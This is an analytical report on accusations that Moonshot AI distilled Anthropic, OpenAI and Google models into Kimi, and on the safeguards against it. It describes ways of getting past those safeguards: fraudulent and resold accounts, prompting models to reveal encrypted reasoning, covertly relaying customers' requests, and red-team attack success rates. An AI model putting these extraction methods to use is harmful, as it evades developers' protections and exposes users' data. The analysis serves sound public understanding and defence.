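The exchanges would therefore be a small addition to a flagship model's pretraining data but a very large fine-tuning set. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek's R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the percentages would be almost the same for it. They are probably lower for Kimi K3, because developers usually train larger models on more text.

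The amount of useful material is also smaller than these totals. An exchange includes the prompt, which the customer wrote. In a long programming session, the software may resend the whole conversation with every request, so the same text can appear dozens of times. Developers also discard wrong and repetitive answers before training.

CNAS makes a stronger claim about the earlier 16 million exchanges, which Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies. It argues that even a third of the tokens would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". By its own figures, a third would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude than to several.

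### Why a small share can still matter

Fine-tuning examples show an assistant doing a job well, which little pretraining text does, since most of it is material like news articles and forum posts. Because the model has already learned the language and many of the facts, a fairly small number of examples can teach it how to use them. R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples equaled only about 0.04% of the tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, but they were enough to produce the results of the small Qwen and Llama models.

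Good examples also make later reinforcement learning more productive, because a student must solve some problems before it can learn from its successes. Suppose a student solves a certain kind of problem once in every 1,000 attempts. In 16 attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once, so nearly all of the computing time produces nothing to reward. If a teacher's examples raise its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81%. CNAS argues in general terms that a fine-tuned model solves more of the training problems and so has more to learn from. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a similar obstacle with small models, which made no meaningful gains in mathematics in DeepSeek's early attempts to improve them by reinforcement learning alone.

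Directly measuring how much Kimi benefited would require training the same model twice, with and without the teacher's outputs. CNAS says that outside analysts lack the base model, the company's own training data and the answers collected from the teacher, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even the version trained without a teacher might have learned from other models' outputs, because DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI models among the web pages it had collected for pretraining.

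CNAS, a think tank, infers that distillation must be worthwhile because capable companies in a competitive market keep doing it. Their continued use of it is good evidence that they expect a benefit, but it does not show how large the benefit is. Test scores do not show this either. CNAS acknowledges that Chinese models' strength in programming and weakness on abstract puzzles could come from distillation, or from companies spending limited resources on the skills that customers pay for.

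## What is the evidence that earlier Kimi models were trained on US models' outputs?

Between February and October 2026, Anthropic, the White House's science adviser, OpenAI and unnamed sources for The Information linked Moonshot to unauthorised distillation of American models. The public evidence that people connected with Moonshot collected the models' answers is fairly strong. The evidence that Moonshot trained Kimi on those answers is moderate, and the evidence that Kimi's performance depends on them is weak.

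Each of these three claims can be true without the next, though people often merge them. If Moonshot's engineers sent Claude a million questions, they might only compare its answers with Kimi's to find Kimi's weak points, without training on them. Or they might train a new Kimi on the answers and find that it does barely better than before. Anthropic can also judge some of these claims better than others, because it can see the prompts that arrive at its own servers but not the machines on which Moonshot trains Kimi.

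### Anthropic's accusation in February

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of sending Claude more than 16 million prompts through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 3.4 million of these exchanges, about a fifth, to Moonshot, over 13 million to MiniMax and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies would have broken its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

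According to Anthropic, Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the activity harder to recognise as one campaign. The prompts focused on reasoning, tool use, programming, data analysis, software that operates a computer, and image interpretation. Moonshot later also tried to obtain Claude's reasoning traces.

Anthropic linked the accounts to Moonshot through request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt, such as account details or a network address. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but Anthropic did not reveal which details matched. An email address that also appears on a researcher's personal website would be strong evidence, while a shared city would be almost worthless. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three of its attributions and wrote that other companies had seen the same activity in some cases, but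 it didn't say whether Moonshot's was one of them.

Anthropic gave more detail about MiniMax's campaign than about Moonshot's. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training, and saw nearly half of the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that Claude model's release. Anthropic described nothing similar for Moonshot and did not say which Kimi model Claude's outputs were meant to improve.

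The obvious candidate is K2.5, which Moonshot had released in January. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that understands images and can direct many copies of itself, and both abilities resemble the subjects on Anthropic's list. But most leading developers were working on the same abilities. The Kimi Team also describe a fine-tuning stage that used examples without images, which they call "zero-vision" data, so Claude's answers about pictures would have been of little use at that stage.

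Anthropic's post gives the company's conclusions from the metadata but not the metadata itself, although Anthropic wrote that it was publishing the post to make the evidence available to everyone affected. The post contains no response from Moonshot. Anthropic also used it to argue that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips, a policy the company had long supported.

### The White House's claim about Fable

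Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, made the accusation that drew the most attention. On 22 July, six days after the launch of Kimi K3, he wrote on X that Moonshot had covertly distilled American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on a large scale. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese financial news item, adds that Kratsios described an internal Moonshot platform for distilling American models. He also alleged that the company had used restricted chips.

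Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, repeated the accusation and called it a heist. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that several AI experts objected to the lack of evidence and called the claims "political" and "reckless". The platform is a specific detail, and the government may have learned of it from intelligence or from one of the American companies. But outsiders cannot check a claim that comes with no count of exchanges, no dates and no named source.

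OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious that week, telling Bloomberg that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

### Could Moonshot have used Fable in time?

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied to Kratsios on X the next day that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Xian joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Nathan Lambert, the researcher who estimated the size of Anthropic's first 16 million exchanges, also doubted that the dates fitted.

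Xian's starting date is wrong, because Fable 5 was first released in June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government applied export controls to the model three days after its release. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The launch date for K3 is also off by one day, though this may only reflect time zones. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI computing, notes that Moonshot's blog dates K3 to 16 July.

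| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends access |
| 1 July | Access returns |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights and technical report |

K3 launched 37 days after Fable was first released. Fable was unavailable for 19 of those days, which left about 18 on which an outsider could have collected its answers. That is only slightly more than Xian's figure.

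Xian is right that nobody could build K3 from nothing in that time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations for each active parameter and each token. Suppose that K3's pretraining used the same 15.5 trillion tokens as K2's, which is probably too low for a larger model. With 104 billion active parameters, this comes to:

6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations

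If each chip performs 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, 10,000 chips would need about 112 days. To finish in 15 days, Moonshot would have needed about 75,000 chips.

But Kratsios's claim could still be true if Moonshot finished pretraining K3 in the spring and then trained it on Fable's answers. Fine-tuning K3 on as much text as DeepSeek used for R1 (800,000 examples, or 6.4 billion tokens) would take about 4 × 10²¹ calculations, which 1,000 of the same chips could complete in 11 hours.

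Moonshot could also have collected that many answers in time. Anthropic later attributed 23 million exchanges over three months to Moonshot, an average of 250,000 a day. At that rate, 800,000 exchanges would take just over three days.

Fine-tuning on examples normally comes at the start of post-training. If Moonshot had added Fable's answers at that stage in July, it would have had to repeat much of the reinforcement learning that follows, then test the result and prepare it for release. A smaller use would have been easier to fit in, such as having Fable grade K3's attempts during the last weeks of reinforcement learning, or using a few thousand of its answers to improve one skill.

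Earlier access to the same model seems unlikely. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Anthropic wrote in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview.

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), provides evidence for both sides. It states that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips. K3 must therefore have been good at programming some time before its launch. The post gives no dates, but this fits better with K3 having been mostly finished before Fable appeared.

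The same post compares Fable with K3 on several tests, including one of Moonshot's own, which shows that Moonshot obtained answers from Fable before 16 July. A third party ran Fable in at least one of the comparisons. Testing a competitor's model is normal and doesn't involve training on its answers, but it means Moonshot had some way to access Fable.

The tests also suggest that Fable's outputs would have been difficult to use as training data. Its safeguards sent some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Moonshot reported that this happened on 35% of the tasks in one programming test. Someone collecting Fable's answers to similar tasks might have received many from Opus instead.

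The most serious problem for Kratsios's claim is that Anthropic has not publicly supported it. Its September account of distillation covers activity up to August and describes only one case involving Fable, which it attributes to Z.ai. Anthropic presents its cases as examples, so it may have left out others, but the account would have been the natural place to mention any clear evidence that Moonshot distilled Fable for K3.

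Moonshot could therefore have used Fable late in K3's development, but there is no public evidence that it did. Even if Moonshot never trained on Fable, it could have trained on Claude Opus, which was available throughout the spring.

### The 23 million exchanges

Anthropic made a much larger accusation on 10 September. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot and names six other Chinese companies. The figures for five of the seven companies add up to about 190 million exchanges, and Moonshot accounts for 12% of them.

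| Company | Exchanges, at least | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover very different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Anthropic also gave no period for the earlier 3.4 million exchanges, so it is unclear whether Moonshot's activity had increased since the winter.

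Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding requests from Kimi's customers to Claude and showing the customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. It said Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Nearly all of the requests went to Opus models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot then saved at least some of the exchanges and built a system for turning them into training data.

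As evidence, Anthropic described some of the relayed requests. In one, an engineer using Kimi to build an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company revealed private code and working passwords. This looks like a real customer's work rather than a prompt Moonshot wrote to test or train a model, although readers have to trust Anthropic's description of it.

The figure of 23 million needs some caution for the same reason. If Moonshot relayed customers' requests at the same rate for all three months, those requests would make up about 2.8 million exchanges, or 12% of the total. Anthropic does not break down the rest or say how many exchanges Moonshot saved, so 23 million is an upper limit on the training examples that this traffic could have supplied.

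Most of the exchanges probably came early enough to help with K3. If Moonshot spread them evenly, about 19 million took place before 16 July. If most came in the second half of July, they would be more relevant to K3.1 Pro.

The US government had made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including Moonshot. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that on 9 September China's Ministry of Commerce rejected them as factually and legally baseless and described distillation as a neutral and widely used technique. Anthropic made its new accusations the next day, so the ministry could not have been responding to the claim about Kimi's customers.

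China's internet regulator apparently took that claim seriously. It opened an investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek over the possible exposure of users' data, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cites people with knowledge of the matter. The investigation doesn't prove the claim, and it concerns where the data went. But the regulator could demand records from Moonshot that no American company can see, so publishing its results could confirm or refute the relaying.

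### OpenAI's accusation

OpenAI was later less cautious than Brockman had been. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign that began in the first week of July and was "consistent with adversarial distillation".

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign.

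OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. It did not know whether the rest was related, so the 15,000 users cannot all be attributed to Moonshot. OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply.

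The prompts from the two busiest days equal less than 0.1% of Anthropic's figure of 23 million exchanges. They came more than a week after K3's launch, so they cannot explain K3's performance at launch. They could have contributed to K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, but OpenAI did not name a Kimi model.

### GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The October accusation is the only one that names both a teacher model and a finished Kimi model and comes from people who may have seen the training. On 28 October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Reuters relayed the story the next day and described its sources as people with direct knowledge. They said both companies had relied heavily on Astra's outputs and that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had benefited. OpenAI, DeepSeek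 and Moonshot had not commented, according to RYT9, a Thai news site.

The dates fit the idea that Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on Astra's outputs better than they fit the same idea for K3 and Fable. OpenAI released Astra in early September, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about seven weeks later, on 23 October. Moonshot also made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so it didn't need to repeat the pretraining.

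Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's gains to much more reinforcement learning. Both accounts could be true, since Astra's answers could have prepared K3 for reinforcement learning, or Astra could have graded K3's attempts. "Relied heavily" is also imprecise, and might mean that Astra wrote most of the new examples or that Moonshot's engineers found it useful for many small jobs.

### What K3's published design shows

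Moonshot credits K3's progress largely to a new architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside the model. According to its launch post, the two main changes are Kimi Delta Attention, which reduces the memory and computation needed for long inputs, and Attention Residuals, which lets each layer of the model draw selectively on earlier layers. K3 also has 896 specialised sub-networks but uses only 16 for each token.

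These changes are real, and anyone can inspect K3's structure in the published weights. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a programmer's commentary, explains that Moonshot also released the code for the new attention method. Moonshot did not get these changes by training on Claude's answers, because an API returns text that a student model can imitate but does not reveal how the teacher model is built.

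According to Moonshot's launch post, K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, meaning it improves more for the same amount of computing. The post and the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), credit this gain to the architecture together with "refined training and data recipes", though The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* attributes it to the architecture alone. A data recipe is the choice and mixture of training text, which could include another model's outputs.

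The technical report therefore supports Moonshot's claim that architecture helped, but it does not rule out distillation. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that Moonshot published its methods for collecting data but not the datasets. Without the datasets, outsiders cannot search K3's training data for answers that Claude wrote, though they can test the new attention method on a small model of their own.

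The design offers an alternative explanation for much of K3's improvement. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, compared with K2's 32 billion, so training it on the same amount of text would take 3.25 times as much computing. If K3 also used that computing 2.5 times as efficiently, the result would be like training K2 with about eight times the computing. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, another commentary, explains that this was Moonshot's strategy. The company argued that developers of open-weight models had concentrated on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning while most of their models stayed at around a trillion parameters.

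K3's post-training was also extensive. One set of notes on the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, describes three stages. Moonshot fine-tuned the model on examples, used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialist models for different kinds of work and levels of effort, and then distilled the specialists into one model. The reinforcement learning used 51 million sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers. Because the specialists were Moonshot's own models, the word "distillation" in the technical report is not an admission that Moonshot used Claude.

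Another company's outputs could still have supplied examples for the first stage or grades for the second. Moonshot has trained on machine-written examples since at least 2025, when *Kimi K2* described a large system for generating synthetic examples of tool use. The model writing such examples could be an earlier Kimi, an open-weight model or Claude.

### Collection

The claim that Moonshot collected US models' outputs has the strongest support, because Anthropic and OpenAI run separate services and each found Moonshot in its own traffic. Anthropic did so twice, in February and September. Both companies compete with Moonshot and want tougher action against distillation, so they have a motive to exaggerate. But either would take a considerable risk by inventing an attribution that a leaked log or a Chinese investigation could disprove. In reply, Xian disputed only whether there had been time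 to use Fable, not whether Moonshot had collected Claude's answers in general.

The campaign's size is less certain than its existence. The companies often reached Claude through resellers, whose accounts carry prompts from many customers. Anthropic found that some accounts it had tied to Alibaba were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Moonshot's requests were mixed with others in the same way, its total could include other companies' requests or leave out some of its own.

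### Training

Anthropic says Moonshot saved Claude's answers to train its own models, but does not explain how it knows what happened to the answers after they left Anthropic's servers. Anthropic named Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as models that had learned from Claude, but it did not name any version of Kimi.

It is still reasonable to think that Moonshot trained earlier Kimi models on US models' outputs. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot built a system for turning Claude's answers into training data, and if it did, it presumably used it. The Information's anonymous sources describe training directly, but speak only about K3.1 Pro and Astra. An August 2026 study also found resemblances between the reasoning of different companies' models, but these can come from similar data and methods as well as from distillation.

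The evidence is strongest for K3.1 Pro. For K3, it depends on Anthropic's account of what Moonshot did with Claude Opus's answers. For K2.5, it is little more than the timing and subjects of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

### Dependence

In February, Anthropic wrote that the progress of Chinese developers relied "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gave no measurement for Kimi. In September, it added that its own experiments had produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. This makes a large benefit to Kimi plausible, but Moonshot may have had worse data, discarded most of it, or already known how to teach the same skills.

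The Decoder noted that K3 came close to the best American models on popular tests but lagged in mathematics and cybersecurity, and suggested that this could be a sign of distillation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in one simulated cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

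This gap is hard to interpret. American companies block many cybersecurity requests, so a model trained on their models' outputs would get few good examples and might stay weak at such work. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, and limited resources could also explain the gap, as CNAS acknowledged about Chinese models in general. Distillation also may not cause such a gap, since Anthropic found that it can pass on cybersecurity skills even when the exchanges contain little about the subject.

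K3's strengths are difficult to explain by imitation alone. In Moonshot's tests, K3 trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but consistently beat the other models, including Opus 4.8. Most of the relayed requests that Anthropic described went to Opus models. A model trained on another model's outputs can surpass it if the developer discards the mistakes in those outputs and adds reinforcement learning, so Claude could still have helped a great deal. But if K3 learned from Opus, Moonshot's own training must account for at least the part of K3's performance that exceeded Opus's.

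Anthropic's claim about relayed requests concerns a simpler form of dependence than training on another model's outputs. A customer who received Claude's answer under Kimi's name would have judged Kimi by Claude's work, whatever Kimi had learned. Relaying could also affect tests run through Moonshot's own service, but not tests run on the downloaded weights, because those prompts never pass through Moonshot's servers.

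## Why would Moonshot switch from OpenAI and Anthropic to Google and Meta?

Reuters' source said Moonshot switched because safeguards had slowed its work and because Google's and Meta's latest models had become attractive substitutes. Both reasons are plausible for Google. OpenAI and Anthropic made their models' reasoning traces much harder to collect between August and November 2026, and by November Google had a model close to their best. The case for Meta is weaker because the two Meta models that outsiders can most easily compare with Kimi are behind Kimi.

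### How the safeguards work

OpenAI and Anthropic combine several kinds of safeguard, which make distillation harder in different ways. The simplest are identity checks. Anthropic wrote in February that it had tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers had often abused. Since 20 November, OpenAI has also required companies to get its approval before they resell direct access to its models. A distiller needs many accounts, so each extra check slows it down and leaves a record for investigators.

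The companies also look for accounts that work together. An unremarkable request, such as one for a careful analysis of sales data, stands out when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands like it. These accounts are hard to find because resellers mix distillers' prompts with those of ordinary customers, and Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. The Frontier Model Forum adds that all the common distillation methods also have innocent uses.

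A company that finds a group of linked accounts can ban all of them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports that OpenAI bans from several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the number rose sharply over the summer. 许 reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts in total, some within two hours of their first attempt. Bans interrupt the distiller's work, but Anthropic acknowledged in February that new accounts soon replaced the banned ones. The number of bans is therefore a poor measure of how much data distillers still obtain.

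Most of the recent changes protect reasoning traces. Both companies encrypt a model's full reasoning, which a customer's software sends back with the next message so the model can continue its work. Distillers had been getting the models to write out this hidden reasoning in readable form. OpenAI said in September that the distillers had done this by manipulating the models, and that nobody had broken its encryption or entered its databases.

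OpenAI now trains its models to refuse such requests. It also uses classifiers, programs that detect a particular kind of content, to check prompts, answers and the instructions a model sends to other software. OpenAI and Anthropic both tie the encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it. Anthropic calls its version "preserved thinking" and began phasing it in on 31 August. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, it also covers customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

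Anthropic puts tighter limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, it has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

Finally, companies warn one another about distillation. Anthropic shares technical signs of it with other AI developers, cloud companies and government authorities, and OpenAI shares similar clues. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as working together on the problem. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which Meta joined in 2024. If OpenAI exposes a network of accounts, Google might therefore soon block it too. This makes switching less useful to a distiller unless it also changes its accounts and resellers.

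### How well the safeguards work

OpenAI published the most detailed measurements in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. It had six AI models act as attackers and try to extract hidden reasoning from two versions of Astra. The attackers saw only what an outside customer would see, and they could change their approach based on the answers they received. The table gives their average success rates. The last column converts these rates into the number of attempts needed for one success, assuming every attempt is equally likely to succeed.

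| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | From about 2 to 500 |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | From about 4 to 111 |

A fall of this size could make large-scale extraction too expensive to be worthwhile. At a success rate of 54%, a distiller that wanted 800,000 traces, as many examples as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, would need about 1.5 million attempts. If each attempt cost five cents, the price of 2,500 tokens from Claude Opus 5.5, it would pay $74,000. At a success rate of 0.2%, it would need 400 million attempts and pay $20 million. That many attempts would also be hard to hide, since Anthropic attributed only about 190 million exchanges to five Chinese companies combined.

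The two versions of Astra differ in both the model and the safeguards, however, so the test does not show how much each contributed to the improvement. An average over six attackers can also hide one that did much better than the rest. Real distillers have months to find a weakness, which they can then use thousands of times. OpenAI seems to expect new attacks, since it advises other developers to record successful ones and try them again after every update.

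Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives "early evidence" that the company's new methods cut the data distillers obtained by around 90 to 99%. This figure comes from Anthropic's own traffic, not from a staged test. Anthropic measured only part of that data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as counting "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100.

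A distiller that had been collecting 100 billion reasoning tokens would still get 10 billion after a 90% cut, which is more than the 6.4 billion in R1's fine-tuning data. After a 99% cut, it would get only 1 billion.

Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers found a method that its classifiers miss, the total would fall even though they still got the tokens. The total would also fall if distillers left for a competitor. Some of Anthropic's improvement may therefore come from distillers who left Claude for GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, because it was an easier or better source.

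### What distillers can still collect

Neither measurement covers ordinary final answers, and distillers can train on those in several ways without the hidden reasoning. A customer who asks Claude to repair a program still receives the repaired program and can train another model on it. Anthropic wrote in February that some distillers wanted Claude to invent tens of thousands of tasks for their own models to practise on. The Frontier Model Forum describes another method, in which a program learns to tell the teacher model's answers from the student's, and the student trains until the program no longer can.

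Final answers and summaries are less useful than full traces, but still useful. According to 许, in an Anthropic experiment, a student model trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. If Moonshot could still collect summaries from Claude, it would lose only part of the benefit.

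Only the identity checks, the search for linked accounts and the bans limit the collection of final answers. They seem to have had some effect. Anthropic said publicly that it had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers and given up "meaningful" revenue. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, each trillion tokens would bring in between $4 million, if they were all prompts, and $20 million, if they were all answers. But the amount of traffic refused doesn't show how much got through, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an estimate of how many answers distillers still obtain.

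Abdullahi's phrase "harder to collect" therefore fits reasoning traces very well, but it is less clear that it fits final answers. The difficulty of collecting traces would be a good reason for Moonshot to look for another source of them.

### Is Gemini easier to collect from?

Google knew long before the reported switch that distillers were interested in Gemini. In February 2026, its Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Google said its systems had recognised the campaign as it happened and protected Gemini's reasoning traces. The campaign was less than 0.5% of the size of the one Anthropic later attributed to Moonshot, though Google described a single case and Anthropic gave a three-month total.

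自由時報 reported that Google has since added other safeguards, including a way to identify models distilled from Gemini. Unlike the safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, this does not prevent a distiller from collecting answers, but it could reveal the distillation once the student model is public. If Moonshot trained Kimi K4 on Gemini's answers and then published the weights, Google could examine K4 for as long as it liked. That might be more worrying to a company that expects American sanctions than to one that has already been accused several times.

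Google has not published a success rate comparable to OpenAI's 0.2%, so the best evidence that Gemini was easier to collect from is indirect. By early December, Google DeepMind was reportedly banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures after a sharp rise in unusual demand. It would have had less reason to prepare them if its existing safeguards had kept the distillers out. But the response also shows that Google could recognise the traffic, so Gemini may not remain an easy source for long.

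In October, Anthropic urged other developers, and the companies that host their models, to build similar defences, warning that distillers could otherwise move to a less protected model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because it loses paying customers to less strict competitors when it refuses them. Even so, the reports about Gemini two months later match that warning.

### Is Meta easier to collect from?

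None of the safeguards described above apply to a downloaded copy of the open-weight Muse Spark Open, so a developer could generate as many traces as its chips allowed.

The problem with this explanation is that K3.1 Pro outranks both Muse Spark Open and Meta's budget model, Muse Ember, on Artificial Analysis' index. A weaker model's outputs can still be worth training on if it is better at a particular skill, but neither of these models is an obvious replacement for Claude Opus 5.5.

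The informant may therefore have meant one of Meta's stronger closed models. Moonshot would then have to get past Meta's account checks and any protection for its reasoning traces, as it would at Google, so the ease of downloading Muse Spark Open would not explain a switch to Meta. This is another reason to treat the claim about Meta more cautiously than the one about Google.

### Safeguards or better models?

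The order of events fits the informant's account. Distillers' reported interest moved from Claude to Astra and then to Gemini, each time after a company had strengthened its safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Safeguards | Reported distillation |
|---|---|---|
| May to July | | Anthropic attributes 23 million Claude exchanges to Moonshot |
| 31 August | Anthropic begins to phase in preserved thinking | |
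| 24 September | Anthropic starts charging for some blocked requests | |
| 12 October | Anthropic reports a 90 to 99% cut in extracted reasoning | |
| 28 October | | The Information reports that Astra is the top target for Chinese developers |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards | |
| 26 November | | Reuters reports Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta |
| Early December | | The Information reports that Gemini is the most popular target |

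GPT-6.2 Astra had been public for only nine days when Reuters published its story, so the fall to 0.2% can hardly explain a long slowdown at Moonshot. OpenAI's earlier measures, including the bans that increased over the summer, are a more likely explanation. OpenAI has also begun to apply some of the new safeguards to the older GPT-6 Astra, which would affect a distiller that had never used GPT-6.2.

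The same sequence could have happened without any safeguards, because distillers also switch to new models when they come out, as MiniMax did when it quickly moved to a new version of Claude. Astra was new in September, when Chinese developers reportedly turned to it. Gemini 4 Carbon, which scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 5.5, was among the newest models in November.

By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both ranked above Gemini. If Moonshot had cared only about quality and could have collected outputs from any company equally easily, it would have chosen one of those two. Its reported choice of Google, which ranked third, makes more sense if something was keeping it away from Anthropic and OpenAI. But if Moonshot began switching in the first days of November, before either stronger model was available, Gemini's quality might have been reason enough.

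A new teacher also has disadvantages, so Moonshot would be less likely to switch for a small gain in quality. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert warns that outputs from an unfamiliar teacher can make a student model worse. Moonshot's engineers would have to test Gemini's answers on Kimi, discard the harmful ones and perhaps change their training methods. But Lambert also recalls that prominent early research on reasoning models was built on Gemini's outputs, so developers had some experience with it as a teacher.

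Safeguards probably led Moonshot to look for other models, and Gemini had improved enough to be a useful alternative. A year earlier, when Gemini was weaker, tighter safeguards might have just left Moonshot with less data. "Switch" may also be too strong a word. Constantin reported that Moonshot had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models, not that it had stopped collecting from OpenAI and Anthropic, and developers often use several teacher models.

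### Does price matter?

Price is an unlikely reason for the switch, because the answers are cheap compared with a developer's other costs. If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges with Claude had contained 8,000 tokens, all billed at Opus 5.5's full output price, they would have cost about $3.7 million. Moonshot's annualised revenue in April was at least $200 million, so even free access to Gemini would have saved it relatively little.

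The cost of each usable trace from OpenAI and Anthropic models rose because a distiller now has to make many failed attempts and replace banned accounts. The models themselves were not becoming more expensive. OpenAI cut the price of its top model by a fifth when it released GPT-6.2, according to 日本時事新聞. A teacher with a higher list price could still be cheaper for a distiller if more of the distiller's attempts succeeded.

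### What the safeguards cost other customers

Restricting access to a model's reasoning also affects developers who have nothing to do with distillation. Many of them build agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task by itself, and want to see how it reached its decisions. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, a developer's response to OpenAI's announcement, O’Shei (2026) argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent goes wrong. For example, if the reasoning includes a plan to delete a supposedly unnecessary folder, a developer who sees it can stop the agent before the files are gone. O’Shei accepts that the reasoning isn't always reliable, but thinks it is often the first warning.

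The objection is stronger against hiding reasoning in general than against OpenAI's November changes. OpenAI was already showing customers only summaries, and the new safeguards mainly closed unofficial ways of getting more. Honest developers can still read those summaries. OpenAI also trains its models to keep answering ordinary requests for an explanation, although an explanation written afterwards may differ from the reasoning that led to the model's decision.

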